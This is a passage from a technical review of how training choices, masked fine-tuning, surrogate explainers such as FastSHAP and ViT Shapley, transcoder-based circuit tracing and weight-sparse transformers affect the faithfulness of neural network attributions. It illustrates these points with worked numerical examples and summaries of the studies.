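Grad-CAM lost its clear lead, although the overall order of the methods stayed similar. Taking absolute values reduced the best score from 0.255 to 0.125, so the sign of an attribution contains useful information here, as it does in the text experiments. The choice of filling made little difference. Fine-tuning and testing with random noise or a blurred image instead of zeros produced rankings that correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96.

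### Which network designs score well

The attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lowest on ViT-B/16. Their ranking was fairly stable across the three, so methods may transfer better than one would expect from the absolute scores. But the best method still depended on the network. Grad-CAM and a close variant tended to do best on networks with high scores, and integrated gradients with a noise baseline on those with low scores. On ViT-B/16, integrated gradients tied for first with a version of LRP written for vision transformers, while attention rollout ranked in the middle.

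Hesse and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and most scores also fell when the layers became wider. Removing batch normalisation raised scores for every method examined, and removing the remaining constant terms raised them further for almost every method. Explaining the logit gave better scores than explaining the probability. The results for depth, normalisation, constant terms and logits also held on VGG networks. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, but removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

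A low score can occur even when the attribution methods are faithful. If a network adds up separate contributions from the patches, integrated gradients with the same baseline as the test gives each patch an attribution exactly equal to the drop in the logit when that patch is deleted, and the score is 1. When patches interact, the attribution and the drop can differ. For example, if two patches contain the same evidence and either is enough, deleting one changes nothing, so a faithful method that credits both looks wrong.

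This probably explains much of BagNet-33's score of 0.797, the best in the study, since its built-in explanation comes from adding up evidence from small regions. It may also explain part of ViT-B/16's low score, since attention lets the patches interact from the first layer. Hesse and colleagues accept that deleting single patches treats features as independent, but argue that any readable explanation needs some simplification of this kind.

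### What this kind of fine-tuning requires

The developer needs the model's weights and suitable training data. This rules out a model available only through a company's interface, unless the company does the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with ROAR, but it adds to normal training and must be repeated for every new version of the model.

The training also has to cover the removals the test will make. Fine-tuning a network with one patch missing prepares it for the single-deletion score but not for a test that removes half of the image. Masked fine-tuning covers every amount of removal, but the model still has to be checked on the patterns that attributions select. It also has to stay accurate on complete inputs, preferably for each group of users or inputs that matters, because an average can hide a loss in a small group.

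Finally, the fine-tuned model has to be the one people use. Suppose two words always appear together in positive reviews, and a classifier predicts "positive" only if it finds both. Masked fine-tuning shows the model positive reviews with one of the words missing, so the model learns that either is enough. Masking one word would have changed the old model's answer but doesn't change the new one's. The test result is correct for the new model but misleading about the old one, which is a problem when auditing a classifier that a hospital or bank already runs. In such an audit, a close match between the two models' outputs helps but doesn't prove that they use features the same way.

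### Building models that can be tested

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should build this kind of testing into their models from the start. It describes two camps in the field. One explains already trained models with methods such as integrated gradients, but researchers keep proposing such methods and later finding them unfaithful. The other builds models whose structure is meant to explain them, but usually only part of the network is interpretable. For instance, a classifier may have a simple attention layer on top of a recurrent network that has already combined information from different words.

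A *faithfulness measurable model* is one of three alternatives they discuss. It can be produced without changing the architecture, for example by masked fine-tuning. No explanation is guaranteed to be faithful, but anyone with the model can measure a given explanation's faithfulness with little computation and search for a more faithful one.

The main practical objection is that companies prefer off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and think about explanations later. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* raises this objection against models with special structures, noting that many companies lack the expertise to build them. The objection is weaker against masked fine-tuning, since a company that already fine-tunes RoBERTa on its own data only has to change how it prepares the batches. It still fully applies to a company that buys finished predictions. Supporters of purpose-built models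 reply that industry's current habits shouldn't set the research agenda, and that legal duties to explain decisions may change those habits.

If a search selects the explanation with the best test result, that result is no longer an independent check on the explanation. The search can exploit any flaw in the test, such as a masking pattern that the model handles badly. A second test that removes features in a different way would help to detect this.

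### Generative language models

Masked fine-tuning relies on a mask token used in the model's original training. Most generative language models predict the next token and have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues left these models to future work, but suggested that developers could mask random input tokens while still training the model to generate the same text, or tell an instruction-following model that parts of its input have been redacted. The second option needs no access to the weights, but doesn't guarantee that the model treats the gaps as neutral. Vafa and colleagues had already trained GPT-2 on incomplete inputs in 2021 to find small sets of tokens that account for a prediction.

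More recent work also evaluates attributions for generated text by removing parts of the input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) calls these parts sources and uses two measures. The top-$k$ drop is how far the probability of the generated text falls when the $k$ highest-scored sources are removed. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation, over many sets of removed sources, between the sum of each set's scores and the actual effect of removing that set.

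The second measure covers combinations that single deletions miss, but it still assumes scores add up, which fails when two sentences in a prompt state the same fact. Neither measure makes a shortened input resemble the model's training data. Removing a sentence usually leaves readable text, so the shift from that data is probably smaller than with masked words, though a sentence that begins with "it" may lose its meaning when the previous sentence is removed.

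## Training choices that change what an attribution shows

Masked fine-tuning prepares a model for one kind of test. Developers usually make other training choices without attributions in mind, but these can also greatly change an attribution, even when the architecture stays the same.

### One backbone, two classification heads

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze a trained backbone and trained two classification heads on it. One head used softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss, which depends only on the probability of the right class. The other used binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question.

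Their main measure was the grid test that Rao and colleagues used, but with nine photographs instead of four, so an evenly spread attribution map would score 11%. The table gives the results for LRP on ResNet-50. MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO train a backbone without labels.

| Backbone training | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, binary | Grid score, softmax | Grid score, binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
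| MoCo v2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |
| With labels | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |

On the backbone of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, the score rose from 19% to 51%. Scores for other methods rose too, with integrated gradients going from 14% to 28% and Grad-CAM from 16% to 42% on the backbone trained with labels. The gains were largest on B-cos networks, whose layers encourage the weights to line up with the input and which have their own built-in explanations. When the B-cos network was trained with labels, the score for those explanations rose from 15% to 87%, and accuracy also rose slightly.

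Gradient times input and Grad-CAM, however, didn't improve consistently on the ordinary ResNet-50 backbones trained without labels. Gairola and colleagues also ran a deletion test that removes the lowest-scored pixels first, so the prediction should stay stable for longer if the map is faithful. Only LRP improved consistently on this test with ordinary ResNet-50 backbones. The evidence for better localisation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for better faithfulness.

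On ViT-B/16, the grid score for attention rollout rose by 0.4 to 4.8 points with the binary head. Standard rollout doesn't use the classification head, so a new head can't change its map for a given image. Either the researchers' version of rollout takes the class into account, or something else differed between the two tests. The images may have differed, since the researchers built the grids from those that each model classified most confidently. Gains of up to five points for other transformer methods are therefore hard to interpret. The gains of 11.7 and 15.7 points for CGW1, a method that passes relevance through the attention layers, are more convincing.

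Both the head's design and its loss affect the attribution. A three-layer B-cos head on the DINO backbone raised the grid score for integrated gradients from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Ordinary three-layer heads also raised accuracy but often lowered the grid score.

### Why softmax leaves the logits partly undetermined

Gairola and colleagues think the cause is a property of softmax. Adding the same number $\delta$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

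$$\frac{e^{y_c+\delta}}{\sum_k e^{y_k+\delta}}=\frac{e^{\delta}e^{y_c}}{e^{\delta}\sum_k e^{y_k}}=\frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

The number can be different for every input, which is how it affects attributions. Suppose a photograph shows a bighorn sheep, and the backbone passes two internal features to the head: a value of 2 from the horns and a value of 3 from the grass. Here are two possible heads for the classes "bighorn" and "dog":

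| Quantity | Head 1 | Head 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Bighorn" weights for horns and grass | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| "Dog" weights for horns and grass | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Logits for "bighorn" and "dog" | 2, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Probability of "bighorn" (softmax) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Scores of horns and grass for the "bighorn" logit | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.82 | 1.36 |

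Head 2 has the same weights as Head 1, except that every horns weight is 1 lower and every grass weight is 1 higher. The two heads give equal probabilities for every photograph, so their softmax loss is the same. But the attribution falls only on the horns for Head 1 and only on the grass for Head 2. Gairola and colleagues built a similar pair of heads for ImageNet, with LRP grid scores of 65.7% and 11.9%.

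Binary cross-entropy is lower for Head 1 because Head 2 gives "dog" a positive logit when there is no dog. This loss pushes the logits of absent classes below zero, so in the grid test the eight photographs of other classes tend to get negative scores, which the test does not count. Part of the improvement may come from a better-placed zero point, without any change in the internal features the head uses.

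The constructed pair shows how much two equivalent heads can differ, but not how much of this ambiguity is present after ordinary training. Gairola and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding any function $g(x)$ of the input to all of a network's logits adds the gradient of $g$ to every logit's gradient but leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged. Integrated gradients and occlusion have the same problem when they explain a logit. Their implementation invariance guarantees equal attributions only for equal functions, and adding $g$ changes the function that each logit computes.

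*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by altering VGG19 without changing its output probabilities. For a photograph with a football, the Grad-CAM map based on the altered network's logit highlights the upper left corner, while the map based on the probability does not change.

This suggests fixing the problem without retraining, by explaining a quantity that the shift can't affect, such as the probability or the logit minus the average of all the logits. In the bighorn example, subtracting the average gives the horns a score of 1 and the grass a score of 0 with either head. Applying the same correction to Gairola and colleagues' softmax heads would show how much of the gain depends on the new loss.

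Explaining probabilities is also difficult when a model is very confident, because the probability is nearly flat and its gradient is close to zero. Srinivas and Fleuret show that gradients of the loss can change drastically even when the loss hardly changes. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. Training that penalises steep gradients makes such ripples less likely.

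### Adversarial training and the gradient

Adversarial training teaches a network to answer correctly on inputs slightly altered to cause as many errors as possible. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) compares the gradients of networks trained with and without this method.

Their test, DiffROAR, carries out keep and retrain twice, first with the pixels that have the largest gradients and then with an equal share that have the smallest. For a share $k$,

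$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy with top } k \text{ kept}-\text{accuracy with bottom } k \text{ kept}$$

A random order gives zero on average, and a negative value means that the lowest-scored pixels are more useful.

Shah and colleagues tested fully connected networks on small images of house numbers and clothing, and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ten broad classes from ImageNet. With ordinary training, the difference was positive for fully connected networks on house numbers but close to zero on clothing; for ResNets, it was negative whenever less than about 40% of the pixels remained. After adversarial training, it was positive on all four datasets, and allowing larger alterations during training increased it.

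The same pattern appeared in three other convolutional architectures. With 20% of the pixels kept, DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG11 had differences of about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training, compared with roughly 15 points after adversarial training. The training method affected these differences more than the architecture did.

The adversarially trained models were less accurate on unaltered images. Shah and colleagues say the test's main limitation is that, like ROAR, it assumes newly trained networks learn the same features as the original. They ranked pixels by the absolute size of the gradient, so negative scores can't explain the poor results. But the shape of the maps might explain part of the gap. If adversarial training produces maps that cover whole objects, the lowest-scored pixels contain little of the object, which increases the difference.

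### A dataset with a known answer

To avoid retraining, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern unrelated to the class. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks all reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the uninformative block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged.

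The ordinary networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues use the term *feature leakage* for gradients that highlight places where the evidence would be in other images.

They also proved a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, half of the positions can contain the signal and the rest never do. For each input, some optimal classifier has a gradient that is equally large at every position that can contain the signal and zero at the others.

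Suppose, for example, that an input has five positions, one containing the class, 1 or −1, and the others containing 0. The sign of $f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$ classifies every such input correctly. At $(1,0,0,0,0)$, the gradient of $f$ is 1 at all five positions. But lowering every number by 0.35 makes the output $0.65-4\cdot0.35=-0.75$, so the classification is wrong.

Adversarial training against changes of that size rules out this function. It allows one that sets any number between −0.35 and 0.35 to zero, moves the others 0.35 closer to zero, and then adds up the results. The new function outputs 0.65 for the original input and 0.30 for the altered one, which is still positive. Its gradient at the original input is 1 at the first position and 0 at the others. Both functions classify the original data perfectly, but their gradients differ because they respond differently to small changes.

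This makes it less clear that the ordinary gradient was wrong. It correctly shows that the output would change if something faint appeared in an empty position. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this response is natural but warn that a user could mistake the highlighted block for evidence in the current image. On the small example, gradient times input avoids the problem because it multiplies the gradient at empty positions by zero.

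On BlockMNIST itself, the uninformative block isn't empty, and five other methods also highlighted it: integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion. The occlusion result casts doubt on the known answer, because if covering part of the block changes the logit, the network responds to the block even though the predicted class stays the same. High accuracy and unchanged labels show that the digit is enough for a correct classification, but the rest of the image may still affect the score that the attribution explains.

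### Training a model to ignore low-scored features

Another approach makes the attribution part of the training. Ismail and colleagues introduced saliency-guided training in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021). During training, the procedure finds the features with small gradients, masks them to produce an altered input $\tilde x$, and penalises the network if its output changes. In outline, the loss is

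$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda\, D\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) summarises the result as less noisy gradients with no loss of predictive performance.

Suppose a network computes $f=3x_1+0.5x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$, so the output is 3.5. Masking the second feature, which has the smaller gradient, lowers the output to 3, and the penalty pushes that feature's weight toward zero. If the weight reaches zero, the gradient becomes $(3,0)$, which is cleaner than $(3,0.5)$. But the original network got a seventh of its output from the second feature, and the cleaner gradient describes a retrained network that no longer uses it.

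The procedure can also make a mistaken attribution correct by changing the network. The gradient is near zero for a feature whose effect has levelled off, even when that feature matters, so training would mask it and the network would learn to predict without it. A later deletion test would then correctly find the feature unimportant to the new network.

In 2023, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proposed verifiability tuning, a related procedure meant to limit this kind of change. It learns a mask for each input together with an adapted copy of the model. The copy should give nearly the same output for the masked input as for the full one, and its output for the full input should stay close to that of the original model, which is the one people want to understand. But as with masked fine-tuning, similar outputs don't prove that the two models use the same features.

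### Separate experts for text and images

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) changes both the training and part of the architecture of a transformer for combined inputs, such as a film poster and a plot summary. The text and image encoders stay frozen, and a new module is trained to combine their outputs. The module contains smaller networks called experts. Some handle evidence found in only one type of input, one handles evidence that matters only in combination, and one handles evidence that both inputs share. An extra loss encourages each expert to keep to its role, and the final prediction is a weighted sum of the experts' predictions.

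Kim and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary transformer on the same frozen encoders, using three datasets and three training runs. They masked between 5 and 30% of the tokens and image patches, starting with the highest-scoring. The model with experts lost more performance on all three datasets, which they interpret as greater faithfulness.

A larger loss could also mean that the new model is more sensitive to missing features of any kind. Kim and colleagues included random masking, and masking the top-scored features caused a larger loss than masking random ones in both models, so the attributions contain real information. But they compared the models by total loss, and a fair comparison would subtract the loss from random masking in each model. The two models also combine the inputs through different modules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

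Kim and colleagues also looked for pairs of features, one from each input, that matter together. On the film data, masking random pairs of important features reduced the main performance score from 0.679 to 0.570, and masking the pairs with the highest joint scores reduced it to 0.560. On a dataset of hateful tweets, accuracy was 0.6796 after masking random pairs and 0.6798 after masking the highest-scoring pairs, so their claim of a consistently larger drop doesn't hold there.

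### Whether retraining reveals what the original model used

When retraining produces a clearer map, the original model may have relied on the same features but had a map too noisy to show them, or the new model may rely on different features. Both explanations can be partly true.

Accuracy is a weak first clue to whether two models make the same predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 that reached 78.01% accuracy, and two versions with smoother gradients. The version that penalised large gradients reached 76.60%. The other, which they call score-matched, reached 72.20%, so it must disagree with the original on at least 5.8% of the test images. Models with equal accuracy can also disagree. Gairola and colleagues' two heads on the backbone trained with labels are each wrong on about 24.5% of images, so in principle they could disagree on almost half.

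In a more direct test, Srinivas and Fleuret computed gradients from each version of the network and used them to remove the lowest-scored pixels from images shown to the *original* network. The original kept its accuracy better when the gradients came from either of the smoother versions than when they came from the original itself. The retrained models' gradients were therefore better than the original's own gradient at identifying pixels the original could do without.

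This is evidence that retraining can help to explain an unchanged model, and it avoids the mistake of testing the new map only on the new model. But a map can do well on this test without containing any information about the original. If it marks the main object, most of the low-scored pixels will be background, which almost any classifier can do without. A smooth map may also do well because it leaves the image looking more natural. The experiment therefore needs comparison maps of similar smoothness, including maps from an unrelated network and a map that depends only on the photograph. If the retrained model's map still does better than these, it probably contains information specific to the original.

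Srinivas and Fleuret treat each logit as a measure of how typical an image is of the corresponding class, up to a constant. In their theory, adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes how typical the image appears but not the predicted class. Score-matching trains the network so that its gradients follow the real distribution of images in each class. The resulting maps may therefore look better because they describe the data more accurately, whether or not they describe the original network's decisions.

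The clearest test would use a model with a known weakness. Researchers could train a classifier on chest scans in which a hospital's tag usually appears with a disease, then swap the tags between scans to confirm that the diagnosis changes. Next they would retrain the classifier with one of these procedures and swap the tags again. If the diagnosis changes in both models but only the retrained model's map highlights the tag, retraining has revealed a feature that the original used. If the retrained model's diagnosis no longer changes, its map may look more sensible but not show the original's mistake. Swapping tags also produces scans much like the training data, so distribution shift is a smaller problem than with blanked-out pixels.

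The same approach works without a planted tag. A developer can take the features that the retrained model's map highlights, change them in the input to the original model, and compare the effect with that of changing random regions of the same size. The developer can also change features that only the original model's map highlights. If those changes have a large effect on the original model and none on the retrained one, the two models use different evidence, even if their accuracy is similar.

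## Training a second model to explain the first

Developers who can't afford to retrain a model, or don't want to risk changing it, can keep using it and train a second model to explain it. This option matters most for large language models, which cost the most to retrain. Researchers then have to measure how much the two models differ.

### Filling in for missing features

Small surrogates such as LIME's linear model or SLALOM summarise outputs that the original model has already given. A larger surrogate can also supply outputs that the original can't give. Shapley values need the output for many combinations of present and missing features, but most networks can't process an incomplete input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, therefore ran the original model $f$ on complete inputs and trained a surrogate $g$ to give the same class probabilities with some features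 hidden:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is a random set of visible features, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with zero meaning no difference. Unlike masked fine-tuning, this method leaves the explained model unchanged and needs only its outputs.

Many complete inputs can share the same visible part, so the best possible surrogate gives the original model's average output for those inputs. Suppose the original gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for half of the photographs that contain a certain patch of fur and 0.3 for the other half. If only that patch is visible, the best possible surrogate gives 0.6.

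This average depends on which features occur together in the data, so a feature that the model ignores can get credit. In the earlier three-pixel example, the first two pixels always equal the label (1 for a cat, 0 for a dog) and the model uses only the first. If cats and dogs are equally common, the ideal surrogate outputs 0.5 with no pixels visible. For a cat, it outputs 1 as soon as either of the first two pixels is visible, because either one is enough to predict the model's output. Each of these two pixels therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25. Setting missing pixels to zero in the original model would instead give them values of 1 and 0.

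Jethani and colleagues count this as an advantage because the scores reflect the information in each feature, not just how the model's formula uses it. For someone checking whether a classifier relies on a hospital's tag, it is a serious drawback, because the tag would get credit just for appearing on the same scans as the disease. Users can avoid this by running FastSHAP with fixed baseline values, but that brings back distribution shift.

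Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, hid image patches by blocking all attention to them. They fine-tuned a copy of the classifier as the surrogate, then compared its output for partly hidden images with the original's output for whole ones. When less than a quarter of the patches were hidden, most ways of hiding them worked well even without fine-tuning. When more were hidden, the outputs without fine-tuning diverged from the original's. This qualifies Jain and colleagues' conclusion that vision transformers need no retraining when researchers drop tokens, since Shapley values also require outputs for images with nearly all patches hidden.

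The KL divergence is an imperfect measure of the gap because a value above zero can come from missing information or from a poor surrogate. In the fur example, the hidden patches contained information, so even the ideal surrogate differs from the original's outputs of 0.9 and 0.3. The two models should match exactly only when nothing is hidden, and comparing them there provides little evidence about the surrogate's outputs for incomplete images.

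### Training a network to output the scores

KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values, runs the model on many incomplete versions of an input and fits a weighted linear model to the results. It has to start again for every input. FastSHAP instead trains an explainer network that outputs all the scores in one pass. For a set $S$ of visible features, the loss compares the sum of their scores $\phi_i$ with the change they make to the surrogate's output:

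$$\Big(g(x_S)-g(x_\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

The scores of all the features must also add up to the total change, $g(x)-g(x_\varnothing)$. With suitable weights on each size of $S$, the exact Shapley values minimise the average loss, so the network can learn them without being given any as training examples. In the two-pixel case, either pixel alone raises the output by 0.5, but the two scores must total 0.5, and the loss is smallest when each is 0.25.

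On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy of one pass through FastSHAP. On images, Jethani and colleagues recorded these times in minutes:

| Step | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training for FastSHAP | 694 | 146 |
| Explaining 1,000 images, FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Explaining 1,000 images, KernelSHAP | 454 | 1,090 |
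| Explaining 1,000 images, integrated gradients | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Counting training time, FastSHAP becomes faster than KernelSHAP after explaining about 1,500 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette. It would need to explain roughly 800,000 CIFAR-10 images to become faster than integrated gradients, so speed alone is a poor reason to replace a gradient method.

Covert and colleagues used the same loss for vision transformers and called the result ViT Shapley. One pass was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 model evaluations. They also proved that the average distance between the network's scores and the exact Shapley values is at most

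$$\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(L-L^*)}$$

where $d$ is the number of patches, $H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$, $L$ is the network's loss and $L^*$ is the loss of the exact values. For 196 patches, $H_{195}$ is about 5.85, so an excess loss of only 0.01 allows a distance of 0.34. That is a loose guarantee for scores that explain a probability and add up to at most 1. In practice $L^*$ is also unknown, because computing it requires the exact values. Most importantly, the bound concerns the surrogate's Shapley values, so it doesn't limit the gap between the surrogate and the original.

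ViT Shapley did well in deletion tests. On Imagenette, the area under its probability curve was 0.69, compared with 0.78 for LRP and 0.95 for random order (lower is better). On X-rays of bones and joints, it was 0.31, compared with 0.54 for the next best method, the plain gradient. However, these tests favour ViT Shapley because they remove patches using the same surrogate it learned from. When Covert and colleagues retrained a new model on the altered images, as in ROAR, several other methods did better than ViT Shapley. They think this happened because the positions of the deleted patches revealed the class. When they removed positional information from the retrained model, ViT Shapley again did best for small deletions.

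### The model's outputs or the true labels

A surrogate trained on the original model's outputs describes that model, at least approximately, while one trained on the true labels describes the data. Suppose a classifier labels every animal on a sofa a cat, although half of them are dogs. Given only the sofa, the ideal surrogate trained on the classifier's outputs predicts "cat" every time, which can expose the classifier's mistake. The ideal surrogate trained on the true labels gives "cat" a probability of 50%, so it can't expose the mistake.

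A surrogate trained on labels is still useful for finding evidence in the data. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, used one to measure how well the top-scored features predict the right class. They found a problem they call label leakage. Most attribution methods explain one class at a time, and if the researcher selects the true class, the top-scored features can make that class look more likely than the full input does.

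Suppose a patient's notes contain two findings. The chance of readmission is 80% given the first alone, 20% given the second alone, and 50% given both. If the patient was readmitted, a method that explains the true outcome ranks the first finding higher, and a surrogate given only that finding assigns the true outcome a probability of 80%. If the patient wasn't readmitted, the method ranks the second finding higher, and the surrogate again assigns the true outcome 80%. One finding seems to predict better than both because the method used the true outcome to choose it.

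*Don't be fooled* compared methods on heart signals, retinal images and discharge notes. On all three, many methods that explained the true class selected top features that gave better predictions than the complete input did. Explaining the predicted class instead stops the true label from leaking on average, but it can still make a prediction look too certain for a particular patient. For example, a summary might leave "denies" out of "denies chest pain" because the word is evidence against readmission.

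The paper proposes SHAP-KL, which gives a high score to features that keep the probabilities of *all* classes close to those for the full input. When the other methods explained the predicted class, methods of this kind came first on the heart signals and retinal images. LIME and a version of SHAP came first on the notes, so it's still unclear which kind to use. Showing the most negative scores alongside the highest would also help, since "denies" would then be visible. Leakage isn't a concern if the user explains the same class for every input, because the choice of class then contains no information about the answer.

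### Replacement layers in language models

Researchers studying language models often want to know which internal features produced an output, as well as which tokens did. Neurons are poor units for this. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) points out that an interpretable feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder is trained to replace a fully connected layer and has many more internal features than that layer, with only a few active at a time.

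Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this idea in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In their version, each internal feature takes its input from one layer and adds to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained replacements for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, and for a small 18-layer model. The largest replacement for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each token.

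The full replacement model swaps out every fully connected layer and runs attention as usual. The small model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easy text. The error in reproducing the layers' outputs was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

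Because errors build up from layer to layer, researchers traced individual prompts with a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes how this version adds each layer's error back to restore the original output. It also holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt, as some versions of LRP do. One internal feature's direct contribution to another is then its activation times a fixed weight. These contributions form a graph from the tokens through the internal features to the output.

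The local replacement model matches the original's output exactly on its prompt, but only because error terms make up any difference. For example, if a layer outputs 10 and the new internal features reproduce 9, the error term is 1. If a researcher then switches off an earlier internal feature, the local model might predict that the layer's output falls to 4 when it falls only to 7 in the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the graphs by changing internal features in the original model and measuring what happens.

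The graph's estimates of how strongly internal features influence one another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. One layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but they diverged substantially over later layers. These results support using the graphs to form hypotheses about short steps, but a long chain of steps needs its own test.

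Error terms represent the part of the model's computation that the graph doesn't explain. In one representative graph built with a cross-layer transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the input tokens, and the rest began at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37%. The cross-layer transcoder also shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3 by merging repeated steps. Merging makes a graph easier to read but can hide steps that the model really takes. For a prompt about capitals, only the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers.

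Holding attention fixed leaves a larger gap. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that an internal feature marking answer B as correct led to the output "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened through attention. For a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, have since replicated and extended the method.

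### Sparse models that are easier to trace

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained new transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could do a simple task. To test whether a part was enough, they fixed the activations of everything else at their averages. Across 20 tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

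One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and tests confirmed it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they use a similar method, although different methods could fail in the same way.

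The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they haven't kept circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small models, some parts have no simple meaning. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would probably be hard to find without knowing the task.

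*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. But an explanation of a sparse model applies to a deployed dense model only if the two work alike. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models together with *bridges*, which translate activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one at every layer. To measure how much the two models differ, they ran part of a computation in each and compared the final probabilities with the dense model's own.

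In a preliminary test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of Python should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used dense models with only four layers. Changing an output in the expected direction also doesn't show that the rest of the dense model's computation matches the sparse model's.

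### SHAP scores on internal features

Attribution methods can also score internal features directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. The linear probe was 76% accurate, and the other, a small neural network, was 74% accurate.

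SHAP explained the probes, but Xie and Al-Moubayed measured effects in the language model. They increased each of 116 internal features in turn and recorded how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects:

| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
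| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, neural probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |

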